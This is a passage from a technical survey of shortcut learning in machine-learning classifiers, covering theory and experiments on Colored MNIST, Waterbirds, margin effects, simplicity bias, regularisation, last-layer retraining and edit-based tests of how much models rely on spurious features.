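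Ordinary training on the pooled data depends only on the average correlation, which is 0.7 if the two training environments are the same size. Since 0.7 is greater than 0.5, Theorem 2 predicts that the classifier will go by colour. It should then be right on 85% of images from the training environments and 10% of those from the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues reported these averages over ten runs:

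| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, from the formulas | 85% | 10% |
| Network trained by ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Digit rule, from the formulas | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained by ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The predictions are close to the measured results. No rule based on digit and colour has an expected accuracy above 85% on new images with the training mix, so the network's 87.4% suggests that it had memorised some of its training images. To reach 17.1% in the test environment, it must have gone against the colour on at least 7% of images. The network therefore followed the colour most of the time, whereas the theorem predicts that it always would. The formulas predict a test error 65 percentage points higher for the colour rule than for the digit rule, and the test errors of the two trained networks differ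 by about 56 points.

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. It scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRM's settings were chosen partly by its performance in the test environment, which gave it an advantage over ERM.

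Colored MNIST is an easy test for the two-feature model. Its designers deliberately made colour a stronger signal than the digit, and the random flips make the two features err independently, as Li assumes. The agreement shows that, when ρ_train is well above γ, a network with pixel inputs can behave much like a classifier with only two numerical inputs.

### How far the model reaches

Li's paper is a single-author preprint with no experiments on real data. The proofs are short enough for a reader to check, so these limitations leave less doubt about the theorems than about which classifiers they describe. Li warns against applying the model far outside its assumptions or using it in place of empirical audits.

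Theorem 1 does not describe image networks well. In Waterbirds, the bird in the picture determines the label, so the core feature should be almost perfectly predictive, but the standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained misclassified 40% of its worst group. One possible reason is that the shortcut is easier for a network to learn than the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses this situation.

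The theorem can fail even for a linear score. Li gives both features the same size, +1 or -1, so a given amount of influence incurs the same penalty for either. Suppose instead that the ground takes the values +5 and -5, with ρ_train = 0.8 and λ = 0.1 as before. A small weight on the ground now has a large effect and incurs little penalty. At the minimum, the outline contributes about 1.18 to the score and the ground about 1.43 (this calculation is not in Li's paper). The classifier therefore gets every conflicting example wrong, even though the outline perfectly predicts the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) varied the scale of the spurious feature and the amount of noise in other features, and compared logistic regression with a classifier that models how the inputs of each class are distributed. Which did better, in-distribution and out-of-distribution, depended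 on these settings.

Some evidence also counts against the threshold as a description of networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with γ = 0.8 and training correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, where the digit is the stronger signal. If the network behaved like the best two-number predictor, its loss in the reversed test environment would be about 0.3. The network with the lowest training loss had a test loss of about 0.5, no better than giving every image a score of zero. Loss doesn't measure how many labels were wrong, but reversing the colours clearly raised it more than the two-number calculation predicts.

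The threshold holds without independence, which Li lists as a restriction, because the slope (ρ_train - γ)/4 depends only on how often each feature is right, however much their mistakes overlap. Shortcut attraction is more sensitive to independence. If the shortcut is just a noisy copy of the core feature, it correlates with the label but adds no information about it once the core feature is known, and training without a penalty gives it no weight.

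The switch is all-or-nothing because the model has only two binary features. With only four possible inputs, a linear classifier cannot classify some beach photographs by the ground and others by the outline. A real network can, as the 17.1% on Colored MNIST suggests, and the two error rates $e_a$ and $e_c$ describe its behavior better than a single label such as "shortcut rule".

The test-side formulas need far fewer assumptions. If the labels are balanced, any classifier that always follows the shortcut has an error of (1 - ρ_test)/2, whether it is a linear score, a deep network or a person with a checklist, and however it came to follow the shortcut. Its error minus the core rule's, (γ - ρ_test)/2, is equally general as long as γ means the core feature's reliability in the test data. Li's model keeps that reliability fixed, but a blurry new camera could lower it. If γ fell from 0.55 to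 0.2, the core rule's error would rise from 22.5% to 40%, and at ρ_test = 0.30 the shortcut rule would do better, with an error of 35%.

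## Why training produces reliance, and why correlation alone does not predict how much

In the two-feature model with a perfect core feature, training never gives the shortcut enough weight to change an answer. Image networks often rely on a shortcut much more, even on Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label.

A model may rely on a shortcut because the shortcut supplies information that the core feature lacks, an explanation that Tanaka and colleagues build into their definition. This cannot explain reliance when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, because the shortcut then has no information to add.

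*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) looks for other causes by studying tasks that should be easy. In all of them, the core feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and test. The shortcut takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature given the label.

The simplest of these tasks has four kinds of input: cows and camels, each on grass or sand. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. On this task it puts no weight on the ground, however strong the correlation, as long as some training examples conflict with it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, approaches this classifier if it runs long enough on the logistic loss without a penalty.

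The same kind of classifier did rely on a shortcut when trained on handwritten digits. Nagarajan and colleagues converted MNIST images into 50,000 random features, which made the two classes perfectly separable, and added a two-valued shortcut that they reversed in the test data. Test accuracy fell as the training-side correlation increased. The digits must therefore have some property that the four-input task lacks.

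### Geometric skew

In the four-input task every cow has the same outline, but real outlines vary in clarity. Suppose the outline feature is 1 for a clear cow, 0.2 for a blurred cow, -1 for a clear camel and -0.2 for a blurred camel, and the ground feature is 1 for grass and -1 for sand. The sign of the outline feature always gives the right label. Many training animals stand on their usual ground, and some of these are blurred. Only a few stand on the other ground, and by chance all of them are clear.

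A classifier that uses only the outline needs a weight of 5 to give the blurred cows a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier puts a weight of about 1.67 on the outline and 0.67 on the ground, so its weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is 1.8 instead of 5. It classifies every training photograph correctly, but it gives a blurred cow on sand a score of 0.2 × 1.67 - 0.67 = -0.33 and labels it a camel.

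Nagarajan and colleagues call the underlying imbalance geometric skew. Fitting all the training examples through the core feature takes a much larger weight norm than fitting only the few conflicting ones. The smallest-norm solution therefore fits the aligned examples largely through the shortcut and uses the core feature to correct the exceptions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found that the required norm grew with the number of training examples. They suspect, but don't prove, that this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

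Write κ for the norm needed to fit the conflicting examples, divided by the norm needed to fit all of them. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and -1, their first theorem, in its informal version, limits its weight in the max-margin classifier to

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_S \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

At κ = 0.01, the shortcut weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. At κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose between these values, and at κ = 0.5 they allow any weight from 0 to 1.

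Raising ρ_train usually lowers κ because it leaves fewer conflicting examples. But κ also depends on the total number of examples and on how difficult the conflicting ones are, so two data sets with the same correlation can have different values of κ.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect on health data, using features such as height, weight and habits to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport, and it classified every test case correctly. They then selected a training set in which public transport use matched the label for 581 people and conflicted with it for 10. The classifier trained on this set was right on 99.5% of test cases where public transport use matched the label and 57.2% of those where it conflicted.

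Li's two-feature model gives every cow the same value of the core feature, its outline. This rules out geometric skew, because one conflicting cow is then as hard to fit by outline as a thousand aligned cows.

### Statistical skew

The second cause applies even when the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, because real training stops long before reaching that classifier. In the first steps, all examples have roughly the same loss, so gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label, including the shortcut. Later steps correct the reliance on the shortcut very slowly, because the loss and its slope have become small.

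The four-input task has an exact solution if the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, replaces the very similar logistic loss. Let u be the margin on aligned examples and v the margin on conflicting ones, as in the two-feature model. If training starts from zero weights and takes very small steps, then after time t

$$u = \ln(1 + 2qt), \qquad v = \ln(1 + 2(1-q)t).$$

The core weight is (u + v)/2 and the shortcut weight is (u - v)/2. With q = 0.9 they develop as follows:

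| Training time t | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut as a share of core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 8% |

The shortcut weight levels off at about 1.1, and its share falls only because the core weight keeps growing, ever more slowly. Training a thousand times longer roughly halves the share. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for all their easy tasks without geometric skew. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and it falls more slowly when the training-side correlation is stronger. They call this cause of shortcut reliance statistical skew.

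Both margins in the table's example stay positive, so the classifier makes no errors on the four inputs. The remaining reliance on the shortcut becomes harmful if the shortcut is stronger in the test data than in training, or if the core feature is fainter. Li's first theorem doesn't cover this case, because it describes the weights that minimise a penalised loss, and unpenalised training never reaches that minimum.

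Nagarajan and colleagues looked for both effects in a ResNet by drawing coloured lines across CIFAR-10 photographs. They used ten line patterns, one for each class, and in one test they added the matching pattern to half of the training images in each class. Accuracy fell by 10% or more when the lines no longer correlated with the class. They attribute the drop to geometric skew, since a ResNet's weights have to move further from their starting point to fit more CIFAR-10 images. But the training data had both kinds of skew, so this test doesn't separate their effects.

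A second test does isolate statistical skew. The researchers made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs, one with each of the ten line patterns, so that the pattern gave no information about the class. They then duplicated the copies whose lines matched the class until such images made up about 410,000 of 455,000. Duplicates add no new condition on the weights, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, but they do change the average loss. The network trained on the duplicated set was less robust to changes in the lines than the one trained on the balanced set. The latter wasn't fully robust either, which the researchers take as a sign of further causes specific to neural networks.

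For linear classifiers on their easy tasks, they prove that reliance disappears when neither skew is present. They don't claim this for deep networks.

### Large margins and memorised exceptions

In the cow-and-camel example of geometric skew, the classifier handled the exceptions through their clear outlines, but it can also memorise them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear classifier that does this. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss.

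Each input in their simulation has 300 numbers. The first is the shortcut multiplied by 10, the second is the label itself, which serves as a perfect core feature, and the other 298 are random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about one billionth, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

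A small weight on the shortcut is enough to fit the aligned examples, since a weight of 0.1 on a feature of size 10 gives a margin of 1. This leaves about 100 conflicting examples misclassified. But each example has its own pattern of noise, so the classifier can fit the conflicting ones by putting weight on their patterns. In the proof, this raises the margin of each conflicting training example in proportion to d, the number of inputs, but disturbs the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. New conflicting examples have different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help and the shortcut usually determines the prediction.

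The theorem requires fewer than a tenth of the examples to be conflicting, enough noise inputs for the classifier to memorise those examples, and a sufficiently large shortcut. Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier very probably gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature. The result depends on the noise, because without it the classifier could fit the conflicting examples only through the core feature and would not use even a very large shortcut.

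Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the loss function. Many researchers had blamed over-parameterisation, meaning that a model has more adjustable weights than training examples, but the classifier here has 300 weights and 1,000 examples. The logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, which leads training towards a classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible for its weight norm. Such a classifier may have much larger margins on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. A classifier that used only the perfect core feature would have the same margin on all of them.

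They prove the converse too: in this task, a linear classifier with equal margins on every training example uses only the core feature if there are more examples than input dimensions. They also trained networks with modified losses that fall as the margin grows to a threshold, then rise. This reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without labels for the shortcut. Since the training data stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence that the usual loss contributes to shortcut reliance in real networks.

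### Availability and predictivity

Puli and colleagues made the shortcut easier to use by making it ten times larger than the core feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The correlation ρ_train measures only predictivity.

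To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated data from a core number and a shortcut number. Each number's sign matched the label with a chosen probability, which set its predictivity. They then multiplied each number by a chosen factor, which set its availability, and spread it across a 100-dimensional input. They kept the core number's probability at 90%, which gives its sign a correlation of 0.8 with the label.

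The two numbers were correlated and neither predicted the label perfectly, so even the statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. The researchers therefore measured "shortcut bias", which is how far a network's decisions followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, minus the same quantity for the optimal classifier. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means the network uses the features in the optimal proportion.

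When each feature was right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53.

Hermann and colleagues then held the data fixed and changed the network. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias increased with the number of layers. In another comparison, with equally predictive features and 32-fold amplification, they changed only the function each hidden unit applies to its input. Linear units produced less bias than ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, or tanh units, which compress large values. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a clear bias.

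They support this with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. In a linear network, the sensitivity to the two features doesn't differ, whatever their amplifications. In a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

$$a_S^2\mu_S^2 - a_Z^2\mu_Z^2,$$

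so the feature with the larger product of a and μ has more influence. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time would outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large (a calculation not in the paper). The theorem assumes little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU network's exact behaviour with an approximation. It gives the direction of the bias but not a usable estimate of its size, because the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

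Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are relatively unbiased, whereas the linear classifier in Puli and colleagues relied heavily on the shortcut. Noise probably explains the difference. In the main experiments of Hermann and colleagues, the input contains only the two features, so a linear model has no separate patterns to memorise the exceptions with.

Area is one source of availability in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network favoured it, even in cases where it was less predictive than the square. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why they so often become shortcuts.

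The researchers also resampled Waterbirds so that the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflicting images fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier, so they concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. On its own this inference is circular, because availability is supposed to explain the excess reliance, but the excess reliance is also the evidence for availability. However, they also edited the images by enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or taking out the background's colour. Each change raised accuracy on conflicting images without altering the correlation between background and label.

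### A shortcut that is simpler than the core feature

A feature is also less available if extracting it takes more computation. When Hermann and colleagues passed the core feature through additional random nonlinear layers, shortcut bias increased. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before, or instead of, complicated ones.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* follows this process through training. Each input has d coordinates, all equal to 1 or -1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, meaning it is 1 if they differ and -1 if they are the same. Neither coordinate predicts the label by itself. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which agrees with the label on a share q of examples, and the remaining coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic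 gradient descent (SGD), using a new random batch of examples at each step.

Earlier work had shown that, without a shortcut, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than linearly in d. With a strong enough shortcut, the same amount of data isn't enough. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it conflicts, even though the XOR rule fits every example.

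The proof divides training into phases:

1. In a very brief opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow by a similar percentage per step, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of this phase, the shortcut determines the network's answer on nearly all inputs.
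3. The margins on aligned examples become large, so these examples contribute little to further training. Growth of the shortcut weights slows but doesn't reverse. Growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially with the average margin, because the aligned examples no longer push the network to learn XOR and the conflicting ones are too rare to make up for it.

The strength of the correlation decides what happens in the last phase. If γ is the average size of the margins, each step changes the shortcut weight in proportion to

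$$q - \sigma(\gamma), \qquad \sigma(\gamma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}.$$

The shortcut weight therefore stops growing once σ(γ) reaches q, which happens at a margin of 2.2 for q = 0.9 and 6.9 for q = 0.999. The theorem avoids this limit by assuming that conflicting examples become rarer as d grows, with a share well below 1/log d. If their share stays constant, the shortcut weight can pass the limit and start to shrink, and the model may then learn XOR.

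The paper analyses this second case only for an idealised single unit, whose XOR weight grows at a rate of 2q(1 - q) ln(q/(1 - q)). This rate is 0.40 at q = 0.9, 0.09 at q = 0.99 and 0.014 at q = 0.999, so raising ρ_train from 0.8 to 0.998 slows learning of the core feature by a factor of nearly 30. In simulations with 100 coordinates, networks learned XOR when conflicting examples were common enough. Some hidden units then carried XOR, but others still carried the shortcut even after the network classified both groups correctly.

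Every batch contains new examples, so the network can't memorise the exceptions. The XOR result therefore describes a different cause of reliance from the one in Puli and colleagues' simulation. This cause depends on the core feature being harder to compute than the shortcut. Li's model excludes that difference by supplying both features as ready-made numbers.

### Group size and variation within groups

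*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains the order of learning with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. It can be broken down into separate patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. Under squared-error loss, the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

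Lim and colleagues prove their results for linear networks trained on data that form clusters, such as cows on grass and camels on sand. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. If a shortcut aligns with the label on most examples, the largest clusters are those where the two align, so the network learns the patterns associated with those clusters first.

The imbalance can remain after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

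$$\frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ its centre's distance from zero and V the average variance within clusters. Suppose q = 0.9, so that the two aligned clusters each hold 45% of the examples and the two conflicting ones 5%, and all centres lie at distance 1. With V = 0.01, an aligned cluster's direction gets about 1.2 times the weight of a conflicting one's. With V = 0.5 it gets 5.2 times the weight. The correlation is the same in both cases, and only the variation within clusters differs.

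Lim and colleagues also show that the shortcut can still dominate a linear network's decisions when the loss discourages large margins, so margins can't be the only cause. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' theorem, which assumes exactly equal margins, but a linear classifier generally can't achieve equal margins when the core feature varies within a class.

The evidence for trained networks is empirical. In a small image network trained on Waterbirds, the kernel patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background. Lim and colleagues also measured a feature's availability by how closely it matches the kernel's top patterns. In real image data, shortcut labels had higher availability and lower predictivity than the true labels. This measure is not circular, because it is computed from the kernel rather than inferred from the network's excess reliance.

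### Regularisation and the number of parameters

Li's model shows that a penalty on large weights affects reliance. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse this effect for linear regression with many inputs in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setup, the label depends only on the core features and noise, but the shortcut features correlate with the core features. To measure reliance, they replace an example's core features with unrelated ones, keep its shortcut features, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the shortcut features.

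Without a penalty, the expected score is zero however strongly the shortcut correlates with the label, as long as the data determine a unique solution. A ridge penalty changes this because it is cheaper to spread weight over two correlated features than to put it all on one. With a single core feature and a single shortcut feature, each of variance 1 and with correlation α between them, their formula reduces to

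$$\frac{\alpha^2 \tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2},$$

where τ is the effective penalty. At α = 0.8 the score is 0 for τ = 0, 0.11 for τ = 0.1 and 0.20 for τ = 0.5. Very large penalties reduce it again because they shrink all the weights.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in a range where reliance still rises with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on in-distribution data will therefore choose a model that relies to some degree on the shortcut, even though the shortcut adds no information beyond the core features. They also relate reliance to the shortcut's simplicity, which they measure by how concentrated its variation is in a few directions.

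The number of parameters also affects reliance. In a model that computes many random functions of the input and trains only the weights on them, over-parameterisation has the same effect as changing the penalty. A developer can therefore alter reliance by changing the model's size without changing the stated penalty.

These results complicate the use of weight decay, a form of ridge penalty, to remedy statistical skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest it because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier, but it can also create reliance, so its net effect depends on the penalty's strength and on how long training would otherwise run. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty that Sagawa and colleagues tried was associated with much lower worst-group accuracy than standard training, though it may also have kept the network from memorising the rare examples.

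### Equal correlation, unequal reliance

At ρ_train = 0.8, the max-margin classifier on the four-input task ignores the shortcut completely. At the same correlation, and again with a perfect core feature, Puli and colleagues' classifier gets about 70% of conflicting test examples wrong. To predict reliance, one would need to know at least the following as well:

| Quantity | What tends to increase reliance at the same ρ_train |
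|---|---|
| Difficulty of the conflicting examples | they are easier to fit through the core feature than the aligned ones |
| Variation within groups | more variation around each group's average |
| Noise in the input | more patterns with which to memorise exceptions |
| Availability of the shortcut | larger area or scale |
| Complexity of the core feature | more computation needed to extract it |
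| Architecture | more layers, nonlinear units |
| Loss and training time | a loss that falls as margins grow without limit, an early stop |
| Penalty on weights | a larger penalty, up to a point |

The entries come from different models and may not combine in any simple way. Developers rarely know how hard each group in a real photograph collection is to fit or how easily a network can extract the background. They can find out how much a trained model relies on the background only by testing it.

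## Measuring reliance directly, and comparing it with held-out accuracy

Finding that an image network encodes the background of a photograph doesn't show that its output depends on the background. The network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of those numbers. If a simple classifier can predict the background from the representation, the network encodes the background, but the last layer may give that information hardly any weight. Conversely, a network whose answers follow the background may still encode everything it needs to recognise the bird.

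### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such unused information. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ordinary ERM, discarded its last layer and froze the rest. They trained a new last layer on held-out images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common, so the background gave no information about the label. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced set contains only 532. To use more of the data, they trained the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

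They repeated this on three other data sets. The CelebA task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the shortcut is gender, since blond men make up only 1% of the training photographs. The MultiNLI task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradiction". The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

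| Data set | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer | Average accuracy (training mix), original | Average accuracy (training mix), new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Only the weights in the last layer have changed, so the network's representation encodes as much about the shortcut as before. The average accuracies fell because the shortcut is useful on data with the training mix.

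Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also measured how well the representation encodes the shortcut. They trained a last layer to predict the background instead of the bird, and it reached 91.4% accuracy on its worst group. If this accuracy were used to measure reliance, the original network and the one with the new last layer would get the same score, because they share the same representation.

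However, Waterbirds is weak evidence that ERM learns the core feature from biased data, because the ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Izmailov and colleagues skipped the Waterbirds training and fitted only a new last layer on balanced images, worst-group accuracy was still 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they included that training. A larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, scored 94.0% without Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it.

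Kirichenko and colleagues have better evidence from networks without pretraining. Each image in their Dominoes data sets has one picture above another. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the shortcut. The bottom picture, the core feature, is harder to classify but always matches the label. It shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the data set. When the top picture also matched the label in every training image, the networks got every example in their worst group wrong. A new classifier trained on the same representation still did well with the digits and the clothes, but not with the cars and trucks, where the core feature is much harder than the shortcut. When the top picture conflicted with the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, the representation held nearly all the information about the cars and trucks too.

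The same procedure shows what robust training methods change. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. After they retrained the last layer, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO therefore seems to improve the last layer's weights far more than the representation. Weight decay seems to do the same on CelebA. Models trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings they tried, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after retraining.

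*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* starts from the finding that retraining a network's last layer on held-out images improves worst-group accuracy even when those images are an unbalanced subset of the training data. The paper first tests an explanation involving neural collapse, the tendency of a network late in training to give all examples of a class nearly the same representation. The experiments do not support this explanation, and the paper instead attributes the success of retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out images.

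Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the errors. They made a clean version of each data set where the shortcut gave no information about the label, and a skewed version where they replaced 127 of every 128 images with ones whose shortcut matched the label. They then trained networks in which some layers learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones, and tested the networks on clean images.

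On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had 2.1% error after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, so the skew added about 16 points. Retraining only the last layer on clean images removed about 67% of the added error. Across three data sets and four network designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, this share ranged from 67% to 88%. Kirichenko and colleagues' result therefore holds for most of the added error. No new last layer removed the rest, because the earlier layers had lost some information about the core feature.

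In the opposite combination, the earlier layers were trained on clean Waterbirds images and only the last layer was trained on skewed ones. Almost none of the added error appeared (at most 0.6% of it in any of the four designs). A developer can therefore remove most of the reliance at the last layer, but that layer produces it only if the earlier layers have made the background easy to use.

### Changing the shortcut and nothing else

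The definition of reliance suggests a more direct test, which is to repaint the ground, leave the animal alone and see whether the output changes. Waterbirds images are composites, so researchers can do this exactly. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey and compared four networks:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
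|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All backgrounds grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the second and third rows, removing the background corrects most of the errors, so the background must have caused them. The network in the last row trained on grey backgrounds, so its Waterbirds training could not have taught it that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary backgrounds was about the same as that of the network trained on the usual biased images. Pretraining on ImageNet may have taught the grey-background network to associate birds with scenery, or it may have had trouble finding a bird in a busy scene after seeing only plain ones. Either way, the difference between the two columns reflects more than reliance on the correlation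 in the training data.

The result also depends on what replaces the shortcut. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to sort photographs into nine broad classes. It was right on 92% of objects against a black background but on only 86% of objects pasted onto a background from another photograph. Both edits remove the original scenery, but the second also adds scenery that may point to a wrong class. An edit can also add a clue by accident. In the Dominoes images, a blank top half has few white pixels, which makes it look more like a 1 than a 0. The network may therefore still be using the shortcut after the researchers think they have removed it.

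Edited images can also show how a network combines the two features. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Li's two-feature model has the same additive form, although on Waterbirds both scores vary from image to image.

Text is harder to edit, since removing a word can change the meaning of a sentence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the process for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that contain the pattern but belong to a different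 class.

For the patterns that pass, one language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a second one checks the rewriting. If x is the original text, x′ the edited text and y the label that goes with the pattern, the effect of one edit is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count the classifier as using a pattern if the average Δp is clearly negative, below a small threshold, and statistically significant.

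Two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), were tested after training on the same MultiNLI examples. Ten patterns correlated reliably with a label, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no". That pattern had an odds ratio of 10, meaning that the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with it as without it. A model can thus show no measurable reliance on a pattern that correlates strongly with a label in the training data.

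Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" predict the label because they express what the task measures. The reviews had 13 patterns common enough to test, with average odds ratios of about 5, and the classifier used none of them by this criterion. The researchers take this as a sign that the method doesn't give false alarms. But an edit that keeps a review positive usually replaces one positive word with another, so the result shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on particular words, not that it ignores them.

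An edit may change other things about a sentence, such as its length. When several patterns occur together, the method usually removes them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. On CivilComments, BERT appeared to use all ten patterns when the edits removed them together, but only nine when each edit removed one pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The method also can't find a shortcut, such as a writing style, that nobody can express as a short program.

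### Comparing examples with and without the shortcut

When edits are impractical, researchers often split existing test examples into those the shortcut would solve and those it wouldn't, then compare accuracy on the two sets. However, the second set may be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. For example, a model that looks for answers near the question's words in the passage will fail when the answer is far from them, but such questions may also take more understanding to answer.

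Experiments on sound show how much this can matter. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained networks to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each target sound, they trained one network on recordings that also contained a particular second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on recordings without that second sound. They tested each network on both kinds of recording and averaged its accuracy on the target class with its accuracy on all the other classes together.

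They compared how the network trained with the second sound performed on the two test sets, and concluded that it had learned the shortcut in four of the five cases. They say this comparison isolates the effect of the second sound because the network and the non-target recordings stay the same. But the target recordings are different clips, so one set could be easier. The network trained without the second sound provides a check on this.

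| Target and second sound | Advantage on clips with the second sound, network trained with it | Same advantage, network trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 points | -9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 points | 8.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 points | 0.6 points | 12.4 points |
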